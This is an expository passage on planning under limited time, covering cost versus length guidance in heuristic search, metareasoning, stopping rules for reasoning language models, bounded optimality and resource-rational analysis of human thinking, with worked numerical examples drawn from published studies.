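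LAMA did much less badly than the theory predicts. Cushing and colleagues' best explanation is that LAMA gives each new state the heuristic value of its parent state. This happens to make the search explore one low-cost region deeply before trying the next, so it usually finds one plan before it gets stuck.

Cushing and colleagues also tested SapaReplan, whose search is closer to plain weighted A*, on the task of swapping passengers between the ends of a chain of cities. The shortest plans were also the cheapest, so neither measure had an advantage as a goal. Guidance by length scored 43.7% with three cities and 83.4% with two, while guidance by cost scored 33.3% and 77.8%. However, the searches by cost used a heuristic weight of 5 and the searches by length a weight of 2. They explain that with a small weight the searches by cost found no plans. Each method therefore ran at a setting that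 suited it, so the scores don't isolate the effect of cost guidance.

### Surrogate search

Cushing, Benton and colleagues (2017), in *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects*, propose a general remedy in which the agent uses a surrogate measure to decide which partial plan to extend, but judges finished plans by their actual cost. A good surrogate tracks cost reasonably well and rises steadily as plans get longer, so that low-cost actions cannot trap the search.

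Plan length is the obvious surrogate for cost, and an agent can count the steps in either the shortest plan or the cheapest one. Suppose a traveller can finish a journey with one flight that costs 10,000 or three bus rides that cost 100 each. A cost heuristic gives 300. A pure length heuristic gives 1, because the shortest plan is the flight. The heuristic in LAMA-size gives 3, because the cheapest plan is the three bus rides.

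Once the agent has a complete plan, it uses branch and bound, which keeps the lowest-cost plan found so far and drops any partial plan that cannot lead to a lower-cost one. In the example of the counter, the agent would find the two-step plan almost at once, keep it, and stop counting upwards when the cost reached 524,289. If the search runs to the end, it returns a lowest-cost plan whichever surrogate guided it, though a poor surrogate makes the search take longer.

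The delivery robot that broke parcels on the cobbles chose its route by a proxy, travel time. A surrogate search uses length only in the evaluation function and still chooses the winning plan by cost. A proxy that differs from what the user wants can therefore help an agent if it guides the search without defining success. This separation doesn't correct a bad measure of success, though. If the robot guided its search by the number of moves but still judged finished routes by minutes, it would still take the cobbled route.

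A deadline weakens the protection, because the surrogate then influences which plans the agent has seen by the time it must stop. The effect can be large in a pancake puzzle, where the agent sorts a stack of 14 numbered pancakes by flipping the top part of the stack, and each flip costs the sum of the numbers flipped. Wilt and Ruml found that a search guided only by the estimated number of flips took 0.7 seconds on average, but its plans cost 508,131 on average. Explicit Estimation Search, which uses estimates of both cost and length, took 1.6 seconds, and its plans cost 934. Greedy search and weighted A*, both guided by cost, could not solve all 100 puzzles.

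Planners that try to minimise total time face a similar trap. If an action can run in parallel with a longer one, adding it may not delay the finish at all, so the search can keep adding such actions for nothing. Cushing and colleagues report results for a planner named Temporal Fast Downward:

| What guided the search | Tasks solved | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing time | 103 | 93.86 |
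| Total duration of all actions, as if none overlapped | 146 | 96.04 |
| A combination | 144 | 132.37 |

Total duration helped the planner solve more tasks but led to slower plans. The combination did well on both, which supports the view that a surrogate should keep some connection to the real objective.

Cushing and colleagues also suggest using the original LAMA if the highest action cost is at most 100 times the lowest, and LAMA-size otherwise. This rule fits the travel and woodworking results, but they proposed it after seeing those results and did not test it on new problems.

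### When cost guidance helps

Cushing and colleagues concluded in 2011 that searching by cost is generally harmful, but later experiments found clear exceptions. In *Speedy versus Greedy Search*, Wilt and Ruml (2014) compared greedy searches guided by cost-to-go, the estimated cost of reaching the goal, with those guided by distance-to-go, the estimated number of actions. They attribute the results to the size of local minima. A local minimum is a connected group of states from which every path to the goal first passes through a state that looks worse. A greedy search that enters one must expand every state in it before leaving.

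| Puzzle | What the heuristic estimates | Average size of local minimum | States extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles | Distance | 2 | 801 |
| Sliding tiles, low numbers dearer | Cost | 87 | 93,010 |
| Towers of Hanoi | Distance | 1,892 | 36,023 |
| Towers of Hanoi, small discs dearer | Cost | 4,416 | 559,250 |
| Towers of Hanoi, large discs dearer | Cost | 201 | 4,663 |

Distance guidance is much better for the sliding tiles. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, the result depends on which discs cost more to move. When the large discs cost more, cost guidance needs only about an eighth as many states as distance guidance. Wilt and Ruml found no support for the idea that distance works better because it predicts the remaining search effort. They showed that local minima become more likely as costs vary more, using a mathematical model with randomly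 placed heuristic errors. This explains why distance usually does better, but a particular heuristic can differ from the average.

Fan, Müller and Holte (2017) go further in *The Two-Edged Nature of Diverse Action Costs*, proving that, in one sense, no set of costs is better than any other. If a search without a heuristic is run from the same starting state once for each possible goal state, the total number of states it extends, ignoring ties, is the same whatever the actions cost.

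The proof considers states in pairs. Suppose state A is closer to the start than state B. The search must extend A when B is the goal, but it never extends B when A is the goal, so each pair adds exactly one to the total. Changing the costs may change which state is closer, but the pair still adds one.

The theorem also applies to the counter. With k = 20, Fan and colleagues' formulas imply that both searches extend about 524,287 states per goal on average, and that ties give the search by length an advantage of only a quarter of a state. The search by length extends far fewer states when the goal is just below zero, but this is offset by goals far above zero, where it wastes effort searching in both directions.

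Cushing and colleagues had already considered other goals for the counter and argued that such an average misleads. If the counter had 1,000 digits, neither search could ever reach most of the goals, so a saving on those goals would be worthless, and only goals near zero would matter. The search by length does about twice as much work as the search by cost for goals just above zero, but it also reaches goals just below zero, for which the search by cost never finishes. Fan and colleagues show that no costs are best for every problem, and Cushing and colleagues show that an agent with limited time may still have good reason to prefer one order.

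Experiments by Fan and colleagues give strong evidence against a general rule about which order is better on realistic problems. They ran searches without a heuristic on tasks from 12 sets of competition problems. In 30 tasks, the search that treated all actions as equally costly extended more than twice as many states as the search that used the actual costs. The reverse happened in only two. In a printing task called PARCPRINTER, A* with a heuristic extended 61,458 states when it used the actual costs and 2,453,418 when it treated them as equal. A high cost can keep the search away from an action that the plan doesn't need, but it delays finding the plan if that action is needed.

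The effect also depends on the search method. When Richter and Westphal tested LAMA on PARCPRINTER tasks, guidance by cost did worse than guidance by the number of actions. Without landmarks, LAMA solved 16 of the 30 tasks when guided by cost and 25 when guided by the number of actions.

### How recent planners handle costs

Later versions of LAMA ignore costs in their first search to find a plan quickly, then use costs in the following searches to improve it.

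This design was still competitive in 2023. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports a satisficing track with 140 tasks, scored as in 2008. At least three of its seven problem sets included zero-cost actions, which make ε zero. LAMA, which the organisers ran as a baseline, came fourth with 68.76 points. The joint winners, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, scored 71.86 and 71.79. In a separate track scored only on speed, a version that ran just LAMA's first search got 40.28 points, slightly more than the official winner's 40.25.

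Scorpion Maidu runs a sequence of 20 search configurations. The configuration given the most time uses several guides in turn, including novelty, which favours states containing combinations of facts that have not appeared since the search last made progress. Novelty measures neither cost nor length, so it is another surrogate. Corrêa, Francès and colleagues (2023), in *Scorpion Maidu*, ran this configuration alone for 30 minutes per task. It solved 84 tasks to LAMA's 80, but LAMA's best plan had a lower cost on 51 tasks and a higher cost on only 5. The novelty configuration produced a single plan for each task it solved, while LAMA kept searching for plans with lower costs.

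## Deciding when to stop planning and act

The planners in those experiments could use all 30 minutes without losing points. Most agents, like the delivery robot, lose something while they plan, so they have to judge whether more planning would improve their choice enough to make up for the delay. Researchers call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

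### What a computation is worth

I. J. Good's type II rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility minus the cost of deliberation, which his type I rationality ignores. Good is also known for the principle that a decision-maker should never turn down free information, though computation is almost never free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives the traditional defence of this principle, that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

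Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a theory of metareasoning around 1990. The value of a computation is the expected gain from a changed decision minus the cost of the time used. If the agent acts straight after computation c, this is

VOC(c) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a | beliefs after c)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a | beliefs now) − cost(c),

where a ranges over the available actions and U is the expected utility of each.

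Suppose the delivery robot knows that the corridor takes 11 minutes and thinks the yard is equally likely to take 9 or 15. The yard's average is 12, so the robot prefers the corridor. If it works out the yard's time exactly, half the time it will switch and save 2 minutes, and half the time it will stay with the corridor. The expected gain is 1 minute, so the computation is worthwhile if it takes less than that. If the two possible times for the yard were 12 and 15, neither could change the robot's choice, so the computation would waste time however quick it was.

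Suppose an agent has a plan worth 50. Successive seconds of search add 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on to the plan's value, and each second subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff.

| Seconds of search | Value of plan | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 58 | 1 | 57 |
| 2 | 62 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 64 | 3 | 61 |
| 4 | 65 | 4 | 61 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 5 | 60.5 |
| 20 | about 66 | 20 | about 46 |

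The agent should stop after three or four seconds. Both are equally good because the fourth second improves the plan by exactly as much as the delay takes away. Searching for twenty seconds gives the best plan in the table, but the delay leaves the agent worse off than if it had acted at once.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An agent can stop planning early only if it already has a usable plan. An anytime algorithm provides one by finding an answer quickly, then improving it for as long as it runs. LAMA's series of searches works this way. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in the 1980s, when Eric Horvitz was developing a similar idea called flexible computation.

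To decide how long to run such an algorithm, an agent can use a performance profile, which describes how the quality of the answer depends on running time. Designers usually estimate it from earlier runs. The gains of 8, 4, 2 and so on in the example are a simple profile.

Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell distinguished algorithms that an agent can interrupt at any moment from contract algorithms, which must be given their time limit in advance. A contract algorithm can fit its search to the limit but may produce no answer if the agent stops it early. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run a contract algorithm repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If the deadline comes after the first run, the agent has an answer from a run that lasted at least a quarter of the time elapsed.

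Knowing the resource limit in advance can help a lot. *Multiple-Goal Heuristic Search* (2011) compares a contract version, which knows the limit, with an anytime version, which doesn't, on ten sets of searches for as many goals as possible. In the robotics set, the contract version found 2.9% of the goals with 5% of the total resources, while the anytime version found 0.1%. With 20% of the resources, they found 69.5% and 58.3%. The contract version did better in all ten sets at both limits, although its lead at 20% ranged from 0.1 to 12 percentage points.

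A performance profile describes typical runs, but a particular search may go much better or worse. *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, by Burns, Ruml and Do, presents Bugsy, a search algorithm that weighs search time against plan cost as it searches, whereas an anytime method leaves the decision about when to stop to a separate procedure. The user sets the weight given to each. If a plan's cost is the time it takes to carry out, equal weights minimise the total time from receiving a goal to achieving it.

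### The case against guaranteed optimality

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) argues that search algorithms should not have to guarantee the best solution. In its example, a general needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant, safe plan in three days, and another can produce a riskier one in three hours. The general would take the safer plan if both already existed, but he has to choose between the colonels, and he should choose the faster one if time is short enough.

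An agent with a deadline may not have time to prove that its plan is optimal. Hansson and Mayer's example is a robot that has eight hours to deliver the mail in an office building. If the building is large enough, proving that a route is optimal will take longer than that.

They also argue that an agent with unlimited time faces a paradox if it prefers to spend less time searching. Such an agent judges a solution partly by the effort of finding it, so the ideal search would examine only the states along the best path. But that search could not rule out a better path, and examining more states would make the solution worse.

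The paradox doesn't always hold, because an agent may know something about the alternatives without searching them. If a road runs straight to the destination, its length equals the straight-line distance, so the agent can conclude without looking at other routes that none is shorter. The paradox also doesn't count against type II rationality, which requires only the best expected result given what the agent knows. Hansson and Mayer recommend the same aim.

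They tested it on the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, using Minimin, a search method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead before each move. Their program had to choose that number using a model of Minimin's performance and a hypothetical user's preferences. This user had at most 10 minutes and 10 megabytes of memory, would accept at most 100 moves, and was about equally happy with a 20-move solution after 8 minutes, a 68-move solution after 6 minutes, and a 93-move solution after 4 minutes.

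Hansson and Mayer then ran 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty. The program's choice gave the highest actual utility 88.3% of the time and was within one step of the best choice 95.4% of the time. It was never more than three steps off, and even then the user lost less than 0.1% in utility. This is good evidence that an agent can predict its own search well enough to choose a sensible setting. The tiny losses also suggest that several settings were almost equally good, which made the task easier.

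### Estimating the value of the next step

Choosing one setting for a whole puzzle is fairly crude, since some moves need more thought than others. In principle, an agent could value each computation by considering every computation that might follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this problem as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, each with a penalty. The agent stops when no computation has positive value. Solving this problem exactly is usually harder than solving the original planning problem.

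Russell and Wefald used simplifying assumptions to decide when an agent should stop planning. Their agent considers computations one at a time, not in sequences, and values each as if it had to act immediately afterwards. They also assumed that a computation about one action changes the agent's estimate of only that action's value. The agent can then estimate how likely a computation is to change its choice and how much it would gain from the change.

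This estimate can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the corridor is worth 10. The yard has two gates, each with a 50% chance of being open. It is worth 20 if both are open and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 5 and the robot prefers the corridor. Finding the first gate open would raise the yard's expected value only to 10, which ties with the corridor, so the one-step estimate gives checking a gate no value. But a robot willing to check both gates has a one in four chance of gaining 10, for an expected gain of 2.5. If each check reduces the total by 0.5 and the robot checks the second gate only when the first is open, checking takes away 0.75 on average. A robot that follows the one-step rule therefore gives up an expected 1.75 by stopping.

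The same rule works perfectly in the example of the plan worth 50, because each second of planning adds less value than the one before. It is riskier when several steps of search have to succeed before any of them adds value.

### When plans expire during the search

So far, each minute of delay has lowered the agent's utility by the same amount. In situated temporal planning, time spent planning counts against the plan's deadlines, so delay can make a plan impossible. If two partial plans each need five more minutes of work and both expire in six minutes, an agent that divides its time equally between them will finish neither.

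*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which a traveller must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes.

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Planning still needed | 8 minutes | 4 or 8 minutes, equally likely |
| Departure | In 6 minutes | 2 minutes after calling |
| Journey | 22 minutes | 20 minutes |
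| Unknown last step | 20% chance of a 10-minute bus ride | Payment takes 1 or 10 minutes, equally likely |

If the traveller must finish planning before setting off, the train leaves before the plan is ready. The taxi works only if planning takes 4 minutes and payment takes 1, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A traveller who can act before the plan is complete does much better. The best policy is to work on the taxi plan for four minutes. If this produces a plan that gets the traveller there on time, the traveller calls the taxi. Otherwise, the traveller catches the train and finishes planning on board, which succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of arriving on time is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

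The gain comes with a risk, because boarding the train rules out the taxi. The planner in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) starts an action early only if this seems to raise the chance of success by more than a set threshold. It must also have spent some time searching plans that begin with that action, since an early estimate may be badly wrong. When computing was slow, this planner solved more problems in simulated tasks for teams of warehouse robots than one that always finished planning before acting. The advantage shrank as computing got faster, and Coles and colleagues note that it could reverse with a fast enough processor, because an early action may be a mistake.

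### The regress problem

Deciding whether to keep planning is itself a computation that takes time. An agent could ask whether that decision is worth making, then whether to ask that question, and so on forever.

Philosophers can answer the charge that type II rationality is incoherent by distinguishing a standard for good choices from a procedure for making them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility does not require anyone to calculate expected utilities at every step of a walk. Similarly, an agent can stop planning at the right moment out of habit, though its designer still has to give it good habits.

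In practice, designers end the regress with a rule simple enough to run without further deliberation. In the example of the plan worth 50, an agent that always searches for three seconds nets 61. If it instead decided before each second whether to continue, and each decision reduced the net value by 0.5, it would make four decisions and net 59. The extra decisions help only if problems differ enough that a fixed limit is often wrong. A satisficing agent instead stops when a plan meets a fixed standard, which someone must still set. Designers can also do the demanding computation in advance by measuring performance profiles, training a stopping rule or, as in bounded optimality, comparing whole programs.

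*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that doing some metareasoning can be better than either doing none or solving the metareasoning problem fully. Coles and colleagues found that even a version of their problem limited to one informative computation and one later chance to act early was too slow to solve inside a planner, so they used rough estimates instead. Their experiment measured time by counting the states the planner expanded, which left out the time spent on metareasoning, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

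### When a language model should stop reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps take extra tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. These tokens are easy to identify in hindsight, but in the middle of a problem it is uncertain whether the model's answer will change.

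Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define the value of continuing as

(chance that the final answer is right) − (chance that the current answer is right) − λ × (expected extra tokens),

where λ is the price of a token. A forecast of the final answer is therefore not enough. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other. Ignoring the price of tokens, the model should stop the first attempt and continue the second.

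Zhou and colleagues tested a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found 379 points at which it already had the right answer. They let it continue from each point four separate times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of the points the model kept the right answer every time, and most of the losses came from a few problems. These figures don't mean that continuing is generally harmful, because the model was already right at every selected point and continuing couldn't improve its accuracy.

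Accuracy among attempts still running is a misleading measure of the effect of length, because easier problems finish first and leave the harder ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, this accuracy fell by 8.3 points, even though the attempts that kept running improved by 8.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues then compared stopping rules on 110 other attempts.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
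| Use the full budget | 77.3% | 2,808 |
| Stop at the best point, knowing the right answer | 79.1% | 1,713 |
| Vote among intermediate answers | 71.8% | 3,087 |
| Stop when intermediate answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 |

Even perfect stopping would add only 1.8 points of accuracy, so its main benefit would be using 39% fewer tokens. Voting illustrates the regress problem, since checking the intermediate answers took more tokens than stopping early saved. None of the 44 practical rules tested on this model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

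Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, had more success with BELT, which uses a small network to read the model's internal states and predict four things: whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will appear later, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple rule combines these predictions to maximise a score, defined as correctness minus λ times the number of tokens. If λ is 0.00001, using 10,000 tokens lowers the score as much as a fall of 10 percentage points in the chance of a right answer.

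Because the four predictions don't depend on the penalty λ, Ni and colleagues could change it without retraining the network. The rule rarely stopped the model at low values of λ, but at high values it stopped the model wherever finishing was unlikely to improve the answer.

On five sets of mathematics problems from outside its training data, BELT cut token use by 41% for one model and 51% for another, with no loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues chose the settings using the same test problems on which they measured these savings, which can make a method look better than it is. However, when they chose the settings on half of the problems and measured the results on the other half, the savings changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

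Reasoning also helped much more in some tasks than in others. When Ni and colleagues used BELT on an agent playing text games, it cut reasoning tokens by 85% in ScienceWorld without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, reasoning raised the agent's success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, and the token savings possible without hurting performance were small and uncertain.

Other stopping rules have transferred less well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks, counting the tokens spent on deciding when to stop. No method was consistently best. On questions about facts, one model scored 52.4% without reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning, but it scored only about 46% with two stopping methods, which also used more tokens than answering directly. They estimate that a perfect rule would have scored 68.3%.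 This is probably too high, because it counts a question as solved if any of 12 reasoning lengths gives the right answer, and some right answers to multiple-choice questions will be lucky guesses.

A stopping rule can also learn from a proxy, such as whether an agent's next action already matches the one it would choose after full reasoning. Oh and Lee (2026) used this proxy in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* and cut reasoning tokens by 42% in a simulated shopping task, with similar success. But if full reasoning would lead to a mistake, an agent that stops at a match will make the same mistake.

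These experiments penalize token use, but the environment stays paused while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses a version of the game Frogger that advances after the model has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. Reasoning that would save the frog in a paused game can therefore finish too late. Training starts with plenty of time per move and gradually reduces it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares agents that plan at length with agents that limit their thinking to respond quickly. The planners struggled to react when the situation changed, and the quick agents made poor strategic decisions.

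## Bounded optimality as the best program for a given machine

A stopping rule is one part of an agent's program, and a designer can compare whole programs instead. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) bases its standard of rationality, bounded optimality, on this comparison. Horvitz had used the term in 1987, but Russell and Subramanian defined it precisely enough to prove that a particular agent meets the standard.

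### Four standards for a chess program

Suppose a programmer wants a personal computer to score as many points as possible against grandmasters under tournament rules, with a clock running.

A perfectly rational player makes the move with the highest expected score at every instant. Computing that move takes time, so no program can play this way in a game as complex as chess.

A calculatively rational program eventually returns the move that would have been right when it started computing, however long that takes. A* has this property for routes, and so does a game program that searches every line of play to the end. But Russell and Subramanian remark that such a game program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Its clock would run out during an early move.

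Metalevel rationality is one reading of Good's type II rationality. For each move, the program runs the sequence of computations that, of all those that finish in time, leads to the best choice. Picking the sequence also takes computation, so this standard leads back to the regress problem.

Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2<sup>26</sup> bits, can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament conditions. That program may blunder in some positions and think too long in others, but it is still boundedly optimal if every program that avoids those mistakes loses at least as many points elsewhere.

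Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that he wanted a definition that was certain to have a solution. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one program, or a small group of equally good ones, must be best. Pollock's reversal argument does not apply here because it relied on an endless supply of longer plans. His other worry, that designers cannot list everything a rover might meet, remains because someone still has to specify which environments the programs will face.

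### The formal definition

At each time step, the agent receives a percept, such as the opponent's latest move or the time on the clock, and produces an action. An agent function f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. The action can be null, for example while the program is still computing. An environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines what the agent perceives in each state.

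At each step, a program ℓ running on a machine M uses the latest percept and its internal state to produce an action and a new internal state. L<sub>M</sub> is the finite set of programs that M can run. Each program produces an agent function, and a function is feasible for M if some program in L<sub>M</sub> produces it. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, because the program must run on M and give the right output on time, while computability only requires that some program eventually gives the right output.

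A utility function U assigns a number to a whole history of the environment. The value of a program is the utility of the history it brings about:

V(ℓ, M, E) = U(the history that results when M runs ℓ in E).

If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The boundedly optimal program is then

ℓ<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(ℓ, M, E), taken over all programs ℓ in L<sub>M</sub>.

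Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, feasible or not. In chess, the best function is mathematically defined, but no program on the computer can implement it.

### Why choosing programs ends the regress

In the last section, an agent netted 61 by always searching for three seconds and 59 by also deliberating about when to stop. These are two programs, and the designer can compare their scores. Each score already includes the time spent deliberating, so the designer doesn't have to work out separately how much the agent should think about its thinking. A further layer of deliberation would make a third program with its own score. The designer makes the comparison once, before the agent runs, and the agent can use the result for every decision.

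The comparison has to cover many situations. For a single known chess position, the best program would store the right move and play it at once. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality and metalevel rationality coincide in this case. A program that may face any position cannot store every answer in 8 megabytes, so it must work some of them out. The best program may play badly in rare positions if that saves time in common ones.

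Choosing among programs can also change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. If players of unlimited ability repeat the game a fixed number of times, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman for players that are simple machines, limited in memory but not in speed. If the number of internal states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the machines almost always cooperate in some equilibrium.

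### The mail sorter

To prove that an agent is boundedly optimal, Russell and Subramanian needed a much simpler machine than a chess computer. They chose a mail sorter that scans the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must deal with each letter before the next one arrives, or the letters jam.

The sorter has a set of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each has a running time t and a quality q, which here is the chance that it picks the right bin. A program is a fixed sequence of procedures. When time runs out, the sorter follows the finished procedure with the highest q.

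If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is its quality and t is its running time in seconds. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can do better than running one, because a quick procedure provides an answer in case a slower one does not finish.

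In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the coming 10 seconds, and the sorter gets just enough warning to act.

| Program | Finishing times | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
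| 2-second, then 5-second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The 5-second procedure alone and the 2-second procedure followed by the 5-second one both score 0.25. No other sequence scores higher, so both are boundedly optimal. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the 5-second one would score 0.30, while no single procedure would score more than 0.25.

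The designer only has to consider sequences that run their procedures in order of increasing quality, because at least one of these is always optimal. There are 2<sup>n</sup> such sequences for n procedures, or about a trillion for 40. Dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences from the best short ones, takes a number of steps proportional to n<sup>2</sup>L, where L is the total running time of all the procedures. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, n<sup>2</sup>L is about 1.3 million.

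Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with these 40 running times, assuming that accuracy rises from 59% after one second to 99% after five. Both the best sequence and the best single network performed best when letters arrived about 10 seconds apart, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. The sequence's lead grew as arrival times became less regular. A simpler policy chose the network that would finish before the next letter 90% of the time. It did poorly when letters came quickly but did about as well as the best single network when they came more slowly. The size of these gains depends on the assumed accuracy curve.

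The designer also needs to know how good each procedure is, but Russell and Subramanian prove that small errors do limited harm. Suppose a learning method finds procedures within 0.02 of the best possible quality for their running times and estimates each one's quality to within 0.01. The resulting program falls short of the boundedly optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, with a probability that depends on the amount of training data.

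### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. If a programmer can make a program slightly faster by replacing one instruction, and the extra speed ever improves a decision, the old version was not optimal. Computer scientists avoid this problem with sorting algorithms by ignoring constant factors and asking how running time grows with the length of the list. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program ℓ is asymptotically boundedly optimal if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program ℓ′ and every sufficiently complex environment,

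V\*(ℓ, kM, n) ≥ V\*(ℓ′, M, n).

Here kM is a machine k times faster than M, and V\* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. The same k must work against every rival, so a fixed speedup would let the program match any of them, though the property means little if k is enormous. The definition uses a faster machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run.

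This looser standard lets one program work under many kinds of time pressure. The universal program uses the doubling method for contract algorithms, running the best program for each deadline in turn. With the three procedures in the table and deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it runs nothing for the first deadline, the 2-second procedure for the second and third, and the 7-second procedure for the fourth.

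On the original machine, this wastes time. The 7-second procedure finishes after 11 seconds, which is always too late, so the universal program scores 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it has the 2-second procedure's answer after half a second and the 7-second procedure's after 2.75 seconds. Its answer is then always at least as good as the one a boundedly optimal program would have at the same moment on the original machine, and it scores 0.55, compared with 0.25 for that program. On the faster machine, however, the best of the other programs would score 0.58. The result is therefore that a fourfold increase in speed is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

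The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can stop then. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the program needs an aspiration level, the solution quality at which it stops, and someone has to calculate that level from the rate of loss.

### People as boundedly optimal agents

Psychologists have turned the definition round. Instead of designing the best program for a machine, they ask what the best program for a human brain would be and check whether people behave as if they run it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out the method. The best heuristic for a decision is the one that maximises

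E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

where the choice is only among heuristics the brain can carry out.

A researcher first describes the problem that people are solving, then assumes which mental operations they have available and how much time and effort each one takes. From this, the researcher derives the heuristic with the best trade-off between performance and these demands, tests it against behaviour, and revises the assumptions if it fails. Revising the assumptions makes it easy to explain results after the fact, since many habits can look efficient under suitable assumptions about time and effort. Predictions made before the experiment are therefore better evidence.

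One such prediction came from a computer search for good strategies in a task where people choose between several bets and must click to reveal each payoff. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the search found a strategy that nobody had described before. A person using it checks only what each bet pays under the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the type of problem where it was boundedly optimal.

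People fall short of this standard. In a planning task that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and about 55% of their planning steps matched the optimal strategy. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, using over 12 million online games. It measures the benefit of thinking in each position as the difference in the chance of winning between two moves. The chess engine Stockfish picks one move after a very shallow search and the other after a deep search. As this benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship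 was somewhat stronger among better players.

Players also thought longer when the obvious move was best but a shallow search left that in doubt. This was sensible because they could not know in advance that more thinking would not change their choice. The study gives strong evidence that players spend their time on roughly the right positions, but bounded optimality also requires them to spend the right amount of time.

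Language models have a similar problem when they must divide one budget among several tasks. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tested six leading models and found that five did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only one changed its strategy more than half the time in response to new evidence and the remaining budget.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes two ways to build limits into a theory of rationality. One is to subtract a penalty for resource use from the score, as in Lieder and Griffiths's formula. The other is to optimise within a restricted class of solutions, as Russell and Subramanian do. The first approach requires someone to choose how large the penalty for a second of thought should be. In the second, time spent thinking affects the score only through what happens in the environment while the agent thinks.

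### The difficulty of finding the best program

A boundedly optimal program always exists, but finding it can be much harder than running it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues define the search as a formal problem in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020). The input is a set of situations, a set of possible actions, a measure of how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible designs for the mind. The task is to find a design whose actions have an average quality above one threshold and whose resource use is below another.

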